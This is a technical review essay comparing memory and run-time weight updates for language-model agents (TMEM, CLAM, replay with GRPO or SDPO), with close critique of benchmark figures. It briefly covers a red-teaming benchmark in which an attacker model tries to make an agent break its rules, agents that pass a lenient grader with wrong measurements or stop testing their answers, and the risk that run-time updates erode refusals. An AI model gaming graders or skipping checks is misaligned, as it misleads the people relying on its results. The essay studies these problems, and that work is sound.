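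The search tests come from the researchers who built MEM1, one of the rival memory methods, and each episode contains four or eight questions. Besides the questions about Koningsdag and *Romeo and Juliet*, the printed example asks which Hawaiian surfer born on 18 October 1992 won the Rip Curl Pro Portugal, and what nationality the anthropologists Alfred Gell and Edmund Leach were. The agent must give its answers in the order of the questions, and its score is the average across all the answers.

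The name of the fourth test, CL-Bench, could refer to either of two benchmarks. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether a model can learn from a document it has just been given. One document describes the programming interface of a fictional drone delivery company, and the model has to turn an operator's instructions into strict pseudocode. A grader checks each answer against yes-or-no criteria, with an average of 16.6 per task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether an agent improves over a series of related tasks. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, and the tables get new names halfway through.

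Ren's team tested TMEM on Dou's CL-Bench, which measures learning from a document. TMEM's appendix lists 663, 566, 471 and 199 tasks in four categories, 1,899 in all, and these numbers exactly match those in Dou's paper, although the title and lead author in TMEM's reference list fit neither CL-Bench paper. Nobody appears to have run TMEM on the other CL-Bench.

Asawa's test measures something closer to what parametric memory is meant to provide, but unfortunately none of the agents tested updated its weights. The test measures gain, the difference between an agent's reward with its accumulated experience and its reward when it starts each task afresh. To compare different tasks, Asawa's team divides the gain by the largest improvement still possible. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of 60 possible points, or 25 percent. The best agent, Claude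 Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, gained 25.4 percent. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 percent.

### The rivals

Ren's team used MemAgent as the summary method on the conversations and CL-Bench. MemAgent reads a long text in chunks and replaces its notes with a new version after each one. On the search tasks, which involve tools, they used MEM1, which keeps a compressed memory from one search step to the next.

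The retrieval agent follows A-MEM, which Omri and colleagues describe as a system that turns incoming text into notes and compares each new note with similar ones. A language model then updates the links between the notes and may revise the older ones. When a question arrives, the system fetches the notes that seem relevant.

The agent with "no memory" seems to read the whole history, although the paper says it keeps only its current working context. Ren's team attributes the agent's high use of GPU memory to the raw context growing throughout the episode. Its score on the full CL-Bench also suggests this. Qwen3-4B with "no memory" solved 4.63 percent of the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, solved only 0.9 percent of a sample of them without the documents, so Qwen3-4B must have had the documents.

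### The scores

Each cell gives F1 and exact match in percent, before any reinforcement learning.

| Model and memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | Search, 4 questions | Search, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no memory | 23.33 / 8.30 | 5.30 / 0.00 | 18.26 / 9.35 | 18.22 / 9.28 |
| 4B, summary | 20.74 / 11.48 | 36.45 / 23.20 | 24.35 / 14.72 | 22.18 / 13.36 |
| 4B, retrieval | 25.66 / 11.33 | 29.22 / 17.76 | 24.82 / 15.13 | 22.65 / 13.87 |
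| 4B, TMEM | 25.72 / 15.40 | 41.24 / 25.54 | 26.74 / 16.26 | 24.51 / 15.03 |
| 8B, no memory | 18.48 / 3.12 | 3.50 / 0.00 | 19.30 / 10.23 | 17.89 / 9.12 |
| 8B, summary | 24.26 / 15.90 | 31.66 / 17.40 | 25.23 / 15.11 | 22.87 / 13.42 |
| 8B, retrieval | 20.92 / 8.64 | 28.99 / 18.40 | 25.36 / 16.22 | 23.45 / 14.12 |
| 8B, TMEM | 26.75 / 20.24 | 41.87 / 25.42 | 26.36 / 16.45 | 25.12 / 15.03 |

TMEM's largest lead is on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3-8B, where it beats summaries by 10.2 F1 points. The test has 500 questions, so a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The lead is 1.0 to 1.9 points on the search tasks and a negligible 0.06 points on LoCoMo with Qwen3-4B.

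Part of the ten-point gap comes from the summary agent getting worse. Its F1 falls from 36.45 with the smaller model to 31.66 with the larger one, while TMEM's hardly changes. The retrieval agent also loses almost five points on LoCoMo with the larger model. A larger model of the same family should usually be better at using notes, so the drop may have another cause, possibly wordier answers. TMEM trains its adapter on concise answers, which could teach the model to be brief as well as to remember. On LoCoMo with Qwen3-4B, TMEM and retrieval have the same F1, but TMEM has four points more exact matches, as one would expect if its answers contained fewer extra words. Brevity can't explain the whole difference, because an adapter trained on free-form summaries also had more exact matches there than the retrieval agent (14.28 percent). Grading the same answers by meaning would show how much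 brevity matters.

Ren's team then trained all the agents with reinforcement learning, using the same data and schedule. This comparison is fairer to MemAgent, which was designed to learn note-taking this way. On the conversation tests, training raised TMEM's F1 by about five points and that of the text memories by about three. If these gains are for Qwen3-4B, as the search results clearly are, TMEM ends up about 2.4 points ahead of retrieval on LoCoMo and 6.5 ahead of summaries on LongMemEval-S. On the search tasks, TMEM scores 31.52 with four questions and 29.43 with eight, both about 4.3 points ahead of the best text memory.

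### CL-Bench, counted in tasks

Small models fail almost all of CL-Bench, so for the main comparison Ren's team kept only the 289 tasks that a larger Qwen model had answered at least partly correctly. This limits the result to tasks that a similar model can already do, though it doesn't obviously favour TMEM.

| Memory | 4B, 289 tasks | 4B, all 1,899 | 8B, 289 tasks | 8B, all 1,899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
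| None | 30.45% | 4.63% | 32.18% | 4.90% |
| Summary | 26.99% | 4.11% | 32.18% | 4.90% |
| Retrieval | 26.99% | 4.11% | 28.72% | 4.37% |
| TMEM | 32.87% | 5.00% | 33.91% | 5.16% |

With Qwen3-4B, TMEM completes 95 tasks, compared with 88 for the agent without a separate memory. With Qwen3-8B, its lead is five tasks. Both text memories do worse than no separate memory with the smaller model, and neither improves on it with the larger one. This makes sense because the documents average 10,400 tokens, so a model can usually read the full document, and condensing it mainly risks losing a rule. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) similarly found that twelve methods for handling context on this benchmark gained little over giving the model the full document.

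The appendix's results for the full benchmark probably take the successes from the 289 selected tasks and divide them by a larger total. TMEM's 32.87 percent of 289 tasks is 95 tasks, and so is its 5.00 percent of 1,899. The counts also match for every other memory, with both models, in all four categories. It is possible that no agent solved any of the other 1,610 tasks, but that seems less likely, because one would expect at least a few lucky passes in eight attempts at them. If the appendix did reuse the successes, the difference between 5.00 and 4.63 percent is the same seven tasks and adds no new evidence.

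The paper's error margins for empirical discovery, which are between 0.53 and 0.62, also can't be standard deviations across three runs. The percentages imply that only 30 of the selected tasks are in this category, so one task changes a run's score there by 3.3 points. The smallest nonzero standard deviation across three runs is therefore about 1.6 points. The similarly small margins in the other tables deserve some caution too.

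### Time and GPU memory

Ren's team measured the cost per episode with Qwen3-4B, running one episode at a time.

| Memory | LoCoMo, seconds | LoCoMo, GB | LongMemEval-S, seconds | LongMemEval-S, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 46.3 | 8.73 | 78.5 |
| Retrieval | 2.03 | 13.4 | 15.33 | 13.2 |
| Summary | 0.94 | 11.2 | 5.12 | 12.7 |
| TMEM | 1.53 | 21.3 | 6.55 | 22.9 |

By these figures, TMEM takes 28 to 63 percent longer than summaries and uses almost twice as much GPU memory. The extra GPU memory makes sense, since training has to keep intermediate results that text generation can discard.

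The times are harder to believe. Omri's team also ran A-MEM, which made about 19,000 model calls to process 1.8 million tokens of history. At that rate, a LongMemEval-S history of 109,000 tokens needs roughly 1,150 calls. To fit into 15.33 seconds, each call would have to take 13 milliseconds. So the retrieval agent in the TMEM paper, which Ren's team calls "A-MEM-style", is probably much simpler than A-MEM, or the time leaves out most of the work of building the memory.

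TMEM's own time of 1.53 seconds on LoCoMo has to cover about six rounds of writing question-answer pairs and some thirty gradient steps. Generating one token with a four-billion-weight model requires reading about 8 GB of weights, which limits even an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, to around 400 tokens per second in a single stream. Even if training took no time, the model could generate only about 100 tokens per round, enough for three or four pairs. The team may have divided the time for building one memory among all the questions about a conversation, but the model sees the question when it writes the pairs, so each question should need its own memory.

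### Who gets to see the question?

The market example shows how much TMEM benefits from seeing the final question while it writes its training pairs. In one pair printed in the paper, the question is which entries are needed to answer the market earnings question, and the answer lists jam at $225, potted plants at $150 and fresh herbs at $120. A model couldn't have written this pair without knowing the final question. If the agent trains on it before answering, the adapter has to remember little more than three numbers already collected in one place.

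The summary agent seems to have the same advantage. In the paper's formal description, every agent is given the task when it writes to memory, and for a conversation the task is the question. The summary agent is also given its earlier notes, just as TMEM's writer is given its earlier pairs. But this reading is based on the notation, because the paper doesn't include the summary agent's prompt.

The retrieval agent probably had to choose what to note without seeing the question, which TMEM had. A-MEM normally takes notes as the text comes in and uses the question only to search them, though Ren's version may differ. The missing question may explain why TMEM's lead on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3-4B is 12 points over retrieval and only 5 over summaries. It can't explain the LoCoMo results, where retrieval did better than summaries with the same model.

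On the search tasks, every method has the questions from the start because the questions are the task. The search results are therefore the cleanest part of the comparison, and they show a modest lead for TMEM.

The search prompt also has no slot for earlier pairs. The conversation prompt does, and if the agent can read those pairs when it answers, its score on that task is much weaker evidence of what its weights contribute.

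### The same text, in the prompt or in the weights

One way to measure the effect of the weights would be to have TMEM write its question-answer pairs as usual, but put them in the prompt instead of training on them, and compare the scores. Ren's team doesn't report this run, although it would take little compute. The twenty pairs printed for the market example come to roughly a thousand tokens, and the context budget for that test is 12,288.

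Three of the four combinations do appear in the paper, in different tables. These are the F1 scores with Qwen3-4B:

| What the agent stores | Where | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Prompt (MemAgent) | 20.74 | 36.45 |
| Summary | Weights | 24.86 | 35.44 |
| Question-answer pairs | Weights | 25.72 | 41.24 |
| Question-answer pairs | Prompt | not reported | not reported |

On LongMemEval-S, a summary in the weights does slightly worse than a summary in the prompt. TMEM's lead over MemAgent there comes from writing pairs rather than summaries, and pairs in the prompt might do just as well. But on LoCoMo, moving the summary into the weights gains four points, and switching from summaries to pairs gains less than one.

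This comparison is only a rough substitute for the missing run, because MemAgent replaces its notes each time while the adapter accumulates everything it trains on, and the two kinds of summary may come from different prompts. Still, TMEM's most impressive result is on LongMemEval-S, where this comparison shows no benefit from the weights. aTTT does include a control of this kind, and its notes helped only after training, but that agent could still read its full history.

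### What happens when someone else runs it

Suri and Manocha rebuilt TMEM as a baseline for their own method and appear to be the only outside researchers who have published scores for it. They also ran text memories with Qwen3-4B. A language model judged the answers, so wording affects the scores much less than it does with F1. The text memories in this table received the question only after storing the history.

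| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| TMEM, question hidden from the writer | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| TMEM, question visible | 43.3% | 36.4% |
| A-MEM | 38.8% | 12.7% |
| Search over raw passages | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| Mem0 | 50.4% | 49.7% |

If TMEM can see the question when it writes to memory, it beats A-MEM on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, which agrees with Ren's results. But Mem0 beats TMEM on both tests, and a plain search over the raw conversation does about as well as TMEM on LoCoMo and better on LongMemEval-S. When TMEM has to write without seeing the question, as the text systems do, it does far worse than plain search.

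TMEM's LoCoMo figures come from 180 questions, the text systems' from 1,540, and the LongMemEval-S figures from 173, so differences of a few points there mean little. Reinforcement learning, which the rebuilt version apparently lacked, might teach the model to write more useful pairs without seeing the question. But it would have to raise the score by far more than the five points it added in Ren's own tests.

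A-MEM may be a weak baseline. In Omri's test with the larger Qwen3-32B model, on a version of LongMemEval with five very long histories, A-MEM answered 42.7 percent of the questions correctly and BM25 answered 47.0 percent. BM25 is a standard keyword search that needs no language model to build its index. The run took 16 minutes with BM25 and almost 12 hours with A-MEM. Omri's team warns that keyword search does worse on questions that need paraphrase or several steps of reasoning. But a claim that parametric memory beats retrieval should at least include a comparison with BM25.

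Text memory systems also rank differently from test to test. Mem0 scored 32.0 percent in Omri's test, well below A-MEM, but it scored far above A-MEM in Suri and Manocha's. The two tests used different models, history lengths and prompts. A single comparison with one retrieval system is therefore weak evidence about retrieval in general.

### Weights and retrieval together

Ren's team did not test an agent with both an adapter and retrieved text, although this may be the most natural design. The adapter could store the gist while a search supplies exact dates and names.

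In Suri and Manocha's own system, CLAM, a hypernetwork reads the sessions one after another and produces an adapter, and a search adds raw passages when a question arrives. With Qwen3-4B on LoCoMo, the adapter alone scores 22.0 percent, the passages alone 40.6 percent, and the two together 51.6 percent. On LongMemEval-S, the passages alone score 41.6 percent and the two together 43.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

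The adapter helps most on the 36 percent of questions where the search misses the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 points. It also adds 4 to 5 points when the researchers give the model exactly the right passages, which they take as evidence that the weights contain something the passages lack. They may be right, but the hypernetwork was trained on a large synthetic corpus modelled on these two benchmarks, so the adapter may also make the model better at answering this type of question, no matter who the conversation is about. Testing the model with an adapter built from a different person's conversations would separate the two effects.

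The combination isn't clearly better than a good text memory either. According to the paper's abstract, CLAM leads all the text-based systems by 1 to 45 points, but with Qwen3-4B on LongMemEval-S it trails Mem0 by 6.4 points, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. On LoCoMo, CLAM's lead over Mem0 is 1.2 points and equally uncertain. The stronger argument for CLAM is speed. It builds its memory without generating text, while the text systems make 12 to 464 language model calls per conversation.

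CLAM's adapter also comes from a trained network rather than from gradient steps during the task, so these results don't carry over to TMEM. The same is true of *RPMem*, which beat the text-based methods it was compared with on PERMA after its gate was trained on data from other users in that benchmark.

### Next to stronger systems

Published scores for text memories are much higher than any in Ren's tables. *TEM* (2026) collects some of them and warns that they can't be ranked together. On LoCoMo, Mem0's reported score is 66.9 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On LongMemEval-S, the reported scores for a system called Zep are 63.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 71.2 percent with GPT-4o.

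These numbers can't be compared with TMEM's F1 of 25.72 or 41.87, because they come from a language model judging whether the answers were right, and a right answer can have a low F1. Even two judged scores may not be comparable. *MemChain* (2026) describes two judges in use for LoCoMo. The original accepts any answer with broadly the same meaning as the reference, while a newer one also checks exact names and dates and rejects unsupported additions. To take an invented example, if the reference is "20 May", the answer "in May" might pass the original judge and fail the newer one.

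The underlying model matters at least as much as the memory. Zep's score rose by more than seven points from a better model alone. A-MEM has a published F1 of 44.65 on LoCoMo's single-fact questions with GPT-4o-mini, while Ren's version of A-MEM scored 25.66 on the whole test with Qwen3-4B. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but most of LoCoMo's answerable questions are single-fact, so the model and the implementation probably account for much of the gap.

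Nobody knows whether TMEM would keep its lead with a stronger model. A stronger model writes better pairs, which should help TMEM, but it also writes better summaries and uses them better. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. From 4B to 8B, TMEM's lead doubles on LongMemEval-S, mostly because the summaries get worse, but halves on the four-question searches.

Comparisons of text memories have moved to much stronger models. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) uses GPT-6 Luna to write every memory and to answer from it, so that only the memory system differs. TMEM would be hard to include in a test like this because it runs gradient steps on the model's weights, which outsiders can't do with GPT-6 Luna.

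## When do weight updates add anything to keeping experience in context?

The comparisons so far were mostly about remembering facts. Ren's team also claims, more broadly, that an agent with frozen weights can look things up but can't learn. Other researchers have argued for this claim in more detail.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare stored text to a diary, which helps only if its owner opens it at the right page. They concede that a frozen model can infer a rule from text and apply it, and they think companies were right to ship text memories. But they argue that without the text, the agent is exactly as competent as it was on its first day.

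An agent can keep its experience as text. What it learns in context is lost when the conversation ends only if the software doesn't save it, although the forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* says that all of it vanishes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) leaves the agent's weights frozen and treats its written memory as the part to train.

Whether to call this learning is partly a matter of definition. For the claim to matter in practice, the two routes would have to differ in at least one of these ways:

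- cost, because the agent pays for stored text each time it reads it and for a weight update once
- capacity, because text has to fit into the context or a search has to find it
- generalisation, if training extracts a rule that the model can't infer from the same examples in its prompt
- skills that text can't convey, such as a habit of checking one's work that no instruction produces

Xu, Dai and Zhang have a theorem about generalisation. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of discount and a house rule for combining any two of them, which makes $N = 4{,}950$ pairs. An agent that has stored $n$ worked pairs can get at most

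$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

of all pairs right, where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the best accuracy the frozen model can reach on a new pair with stored examples in its prompt. If $\bar{\alpha}$ is 60 percent and the target is 90, the agent has to store about 3,713 pairs. A suitable learner that changes its weights could need far fewer, because it only has to learn the rule.

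The result depends on $\bar{\alpha}$. If twenty examples in the prompt are enough for the model to work out the rule, the theorem no longer applies, as the paper acknowledges. The other half of the theorem assumes a learner that reliably finds the right rule within a limited class, and gradient steps on an adapter may not do that. In O'Neill's study, the models could recite a newly trained fact but often couldn't apply it.

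### A direct comparison

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested both routes under the same conditions. The team, from Apple and UC San Diego, gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 issues in the code of xarray, a Python library, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified
- 21 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, such as sorting holiday photos into folders
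- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory
- 44 faulty database queries from BIRD-Critic, all on one financial database

The agent works through one environment's tasks in sequence. It first makes 16 separate attempts at each task, which a grader marks. Only these attempts count towards the score, so the score reflects what the agent learned from earlier tasks. The agent then learns from the marked attempts, practises on the same task for one or two more rounds, and moves on to the next. The team ran every method with five different task orders.

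To adapt through context, the agent rereads up to 75,776 tokens of its earlier attempts, in full. It keeps either the best attempt from each round, even if it failed, or only successful attempts. When the space is full, it either drops the oldest attempts or stops adding new ones. These two choices give four replay policies. Each policy, as well as no replay, can be combined with frozen weights or either of two training rules. This gives 14 ways of adapting, plus an untrained baseline with frozen weights and no replay.

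All the learning takes place between episodes, and the adapter carries over to all later tasks in that environment. The results therefore don't directly apply to TMEM or aTTT, which train during an episode.

### Learning from scores and learning from hindsight

GRPO, which Ren's team used to prepare TMEM's base model before release, here trains an adapter while the agent is in use. It compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average of its round:

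$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25. GRPO limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. It applies the same weight to every step in an attempt, so it can't single out which of forty steps made the difference. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the agent learns nothing.

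SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) uses a second copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher reads the same prompt as the agent plus some hindsight $h$, which is a successful attempt from the same round or, if there was none, the feedback on the failed attempt. It doesn't write a new answer. For each token of the agent's original attempt, training moves the agent's probabilities towards those of the teacher by reducing

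$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, x, h, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far and $\bar\theta$ are the teacher's weights, which slowly follow the agent's. This is context distillation with hindsight in place of a document. SDPO can learn from a round in which every attempt failed, but only if the teacher can do something useful with the feedback.

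### What replay and training achieved

The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors for the mean. "Replay" is the policy with the highest mean. It keeps only successful attempts and stops adding them when the space is full.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
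| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
| Replay | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| Replay and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
| Replay and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

Replay alone adds 20.6 points to the mean, GRPO alone adds 8.2, and SDPO alone makes the agent slightly worse. BIRD-Critic is the only environment where GRPO does about as well as replay, and it has twice as many tasks as the others. This might mean that training helps more over longer runs, but one environment is weak evidence.

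Under one of the other policies, replay raised success on xarray from 13.4 to 35.6 percent, even though an average of only 3.2 earlier xarray tasks fit into the context. In a follow-up with one task order, stored attempts from each of the other three environments also helped with xarray, so knowledge of its code can't explain the whole gain. Replay also left fewer attempts unfinished. A few complete examples may simply teach a small model to submit its work within the 40-turn limit, which a stronger model might not need to learn.

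### Is the gain from GRPO secure?

Adding GRPO to the best replay policy raised the mean by 2.2 points. The paired differences for the five task orders were −0.6, +2.5, +0.4, +6.7 and +2.3, so more than half of the total comes from a single order. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these five differences runs from about −1.2 to +5.7, so the gain could be due to chance. On AppWorld, adding GRPO lowered success by almost four points.

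There is better evidence that GRPO adds something to replay in general. It raised the mean under all four policies, by an average of 3.0 points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.5. In two larger environments, tested with one task order each, GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best replay policy.

Eight GRPO training steps per task helped most with the policy that keeps failed attempts and stops adding when full. They raised its score from 43.5 to 49.8 percent and improved it in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But keeping only the successful attempts raises the same policy to 49.4 percent without any training, which is about the same gain.

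Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested what agents retain once the text is gone, the question that matters to Xu, Dai and Zhang. They took agents that had adapted with both replay and GRPO and removed one part at a time. With one policy on xarray, the full agent solved 43.8 percent of tasks, the adapter alone 32.1 percent and the stored attempts alone 23.6 percent, so the weights did retain something useful. On AppWorld, however, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model. The agents had already practised on all of these tasks, so the results don't show whether the adapter had learned a skill or memorised solutions.

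### The checks that replay removed

The team also counted what the agents did in each attempt. With replay, they spent fewer steps searching code, reading documentation and exploring rooms, because earlier attempts already contained that information. But on BIRD-Critic they stopped testing their answers. In the last task of one run, the agent with replay submitted a query without running anything first in all 16 attempts, while the untrained agent ran a query before submitting in all 16 of its attempts.

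Adding GRPO partly restored such checks. On BIRD-Critic, agents with both replay and GRPO ran fewer queries at first, then returned towards the untrained agent's level. On xarray they more often reran the same test after changing the code, and on AppWorld they more often looked at the result before finishing. They did not go back to the repeated searches. The team argues that past attempts encourage shortcuts, and that GRPO makes a shortcut less likely when it leads to failure.

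The checks would be a good example of a skill that text doesn't convey if they caused the higher scores, but the traces don't show that they did. In the BIRD-Critic task above, neither agent ever passed, because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified. In an AppWorld example, the agent has to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With replay alone, it wrongly asks three roommates for $31.25 each. With GRPO added, it asks for the correct amount, $29.75, before it reads the requests back, so the check didn't correct anything. The study also doesn't test whether a line in the prompt, such as "run your query before you submit it", has the same effect as GRPO.

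GRPO also reinforces whatever the grader accepts. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must melt some chocolate, measure the temperature at which it melts and choose a box according to whether this is above −10 °C. In the four attempts printed in the paper, the agent reports 10, 33, 54 and 161 °C, three of them measured on the pot. All four attempts pass because every reading is above −10 °C and so leads to the same box.

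### Where weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a different kind of task. The agent, Qwen3-8B, gets a system prompt with several rules, and a second model has up to three turns to make it break one. The attacker sees what failed and adapts. Each of the 100 scenarios happens only once, which rules out GRPO because there is no group of attempts to compare. Instead, the software stores each attempt and trains an adapter on it repeatedly while the agent keeps working.

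After going through all the scenarios, the agent trained with SDPO resisted 75.2 percent of the attacks, compared with 27.2 percent for the untrained model and 24.1 percent for an agent that kept past feedback in its context. This test reused the training scenarios. On scenarios they had not yet seen, the SDPO agent resisted 61.2 percent of attacks and the agent with feedback in context resisted 28.3 percent, so memorisation alone does not explain the lead.

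However, the context agent was at a disadvantage. Its prompt contained up to 20,000 tokens of earlier attacks, verdicts and some standard feedback, but none of its own successful replies, which SDPO's teacher did see. In the Apple study, the best replay policy kept whole successful attempts. Fallah and colleagues therefore show that training beats a list of past attacks, which is weaker evidence than a win over a context that also included successful replies.

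Still, there is a plausible reason for weight updates to work better here. The rules are already in the prompt, and the model breaks them anyway. More text telling it to obey adds little information, whereas training can change how strongly it responds to the rules it has. The type of feedback may also explain why SDPO did so well here and so badly in the Apple study. Here, the feedback on a failure is an instruction to follow every rule exactly, which a teacher can act on immediately, whereas a teacher can't work out how to fix a bug from "Three of five tests pass".

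SDPO did poorly in the Apple study, and *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports similar trouble. Neither self-distillation nor learning from wins and losses worked reliably with Qwen3.5-9B on a stream of puzzle games. With self-distillation, the model often mistook the teacher's suggested move for one it had already made, and it played worse than before training. Imitating a teacher's moves did work, but an agent can do this only if it has a better player to imitate. The method cut spending on held-out tasks by 27 percent with one user and 39 percent with two, excluding tasks used to choose the settings.

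Training also did better in a broader comparison. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight methods of adapting Qwen3-8B to three unrelated subjects in sequence: tool use, financial questions and biology. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40 percent but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only one method, a form of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. GRPO was best at learning facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, while distillation was poor at replacing outdated ones. On sequences of tasks where each action changes the next situation, both a written playbook and fine-tuning beat the untrained model.

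Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. But their prompt methods had to use a single text across three subjects. In practice, an agent could keep one prompt per subject and load the right one, so the biology stage couldn't damage the financial prompt. The eight methods also don't include retrieval, which would be the natural way to handle a fact that changes every month.

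Text did better in two other studies. In the preregistered main test of *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent in a simulated physical environment had a success rate 23 percentage points higher with retrieved experience than with the same kind of experience distilled into its weights. In a comparison that was not preregistered, retrieval raised the success rate by 34 points when the weights were identical. In *EvoTest* (He et al., 2026), an agent that rewrote its prompt and memory after each round of a text game did better than one that fine-tuned its weights between rounds.

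### Letting the model decide when to train

If training helps on some tasks and harms on others, an agent could try to predict which is which. In Lu and Kankanhalli's *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the model can answer a question directly, train a new adapter with one of five methods, or load an adapter from an earlier question. Before deployment, reinforcement learning teaches it to choose, with the reward

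$$R = \Delta U - \lambda\, \Delta C$$

where $\Delta U$ is the improvement over a direct answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra computation and $\lambda$ sets the price of computation. (The full reward also has a small penalty for invalid actions.)

With Qwen2.5-7B, the learned policy raised accuracy on 176 questions from 25.6 to 51.0 percent, while no fixed method got above 33.5 percent. Always training on text the model writes itself, as in the method of Zweiger's team, raised accuracy by 43 points on questions about a passage but lowered it by 37 points on maths. The model's choices were still far from perfect. On questions about long texts, the learned policy gained only 13 points, compared with 77 for always training on the incoming text.

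Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately selected questions on which training tends to help, so an ordinary mix of questions would show a smaller gain. They also didn't compare their system with an agent that keeps its experience as text. The results support the view that no single update method suits every task, but not the view that weight updates are better than notes kept as text.

ASCENT (Haodong Lu and Dong Gong, October 2026) is closer to the Apple study. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe it as a system that keeps updating persistent weights over a stream of agent tasks, and according to its subtitle, the method is self-distillation of verified experience. Filtering for verified experience should help if the Apple results for successful attempts carry over from replay to training.

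### Learning from rewards without training

Rewards can also change an agent's behaviour without gradient steps. JitRL, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, stores each past situation with the action taken and the reward that followed. In a new situation $s$, it looks up similar ones, estimates how much better each action $a$ did than the average, and adjusts the model's score $z$ for that action:

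$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta \hat{A}(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent is equally likely to search a page or scroll through it. In four similar cases, searching earned 0.8 on average and scrolling 0.2. The overall average was 0.5, so the estimated advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. With $\beta = 2$, the scores move by +0.6 and −0.6, and the probability of searching rises from 50 to 77 percent. The paper proves that the resulting policy maximizes expected advantage minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Much reinforcement learning optimizes the same objective with gradient steps.

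On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, JitRL succeeded in about 47 percent of attempts, compared with 41 percent for an agent that kept full transcripts in its context and 36 percent for one that didn't learn. Each agent tried every task five times in a row, so the memory often contained earlier attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues also report that JitRL beat fine-tuned agents at less than a thirtieth of the cost, but JitRL ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the fine-tuned agents on Llama and Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

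*Memento* also leaves the language model frozen. It stores past cases and uses light reinforcement learning to get better at choosing which one to consult. Xu, Dai and Zhang would count such a trained selector as genuine learning. JitRL is harder to classify, because the lesson is neither in the weights nor in the text the model reads. Anyone who argues that a system with frozen weights cannot learn has to show that neither method counts as learning.

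### When each route wins

Keeping experience as text in context is the better choice when an agent lacks information it would be able to use. This was the case in most of the Apple study, where a handful of earlier attempts in context helped more than training on hundreds of attempts. Text also works after a single experience, without a grader. A basic obstacle to using GRPO within an episode is that it needs several finished and graded attempts at the same task, and an agent in the middle of its only attempt has none.

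Training works better than keeping experience in context when the model already has the information but doesn't act on it, as in the rule-following test, and when the results can be marked reliably. It also becomes more attractive when the useful experience no longer fits in the context. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, uses training for hard problems marked only pass or fail, where the model may need more attempts than its context can hold.

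Whether weight updates save computation depends on how often the agent will need the lesson. One training pass over a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so five passes take about as much as fifteen readings. An adapter can make up for this if it serves thousands of tasks, but not if it serves one question. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, so an adapter must be used more times before it saves any. Using replay and GRPO together saves nothing on reading, because the old attempts stay in the context.

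Some researchers want to use the two routes at different speeds. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes keeping new experience in a separate memory and training the main model on it only occasionally. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft alternate between extracting lessons as text and training on them. The agent then has to know when it can do without the text. *ENGRAM* (2026) stops retrieving a stored lesson only if the updated model does well enough without it, compared with the original model with the lesson in its prompt.

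## Do run-time updates weaken a model's safety training?

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and to ask before it does something irreversible. Run-time updates store new lessons in the same weights that hold this safety training. TMEM and aTTT train only on new text from the episode, so their losses don't rise when the model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request.

The inner product between gradients, which explained why training on users' questions can improve the answers, also applies to refusals. Learning a new text weakens a refusal if their gradients point in opposite directions, and these changes can add up over an episode. The product may be close to zero if the text has nothing to do with harmful requests, in which case learning it would have little effect on the refusal.

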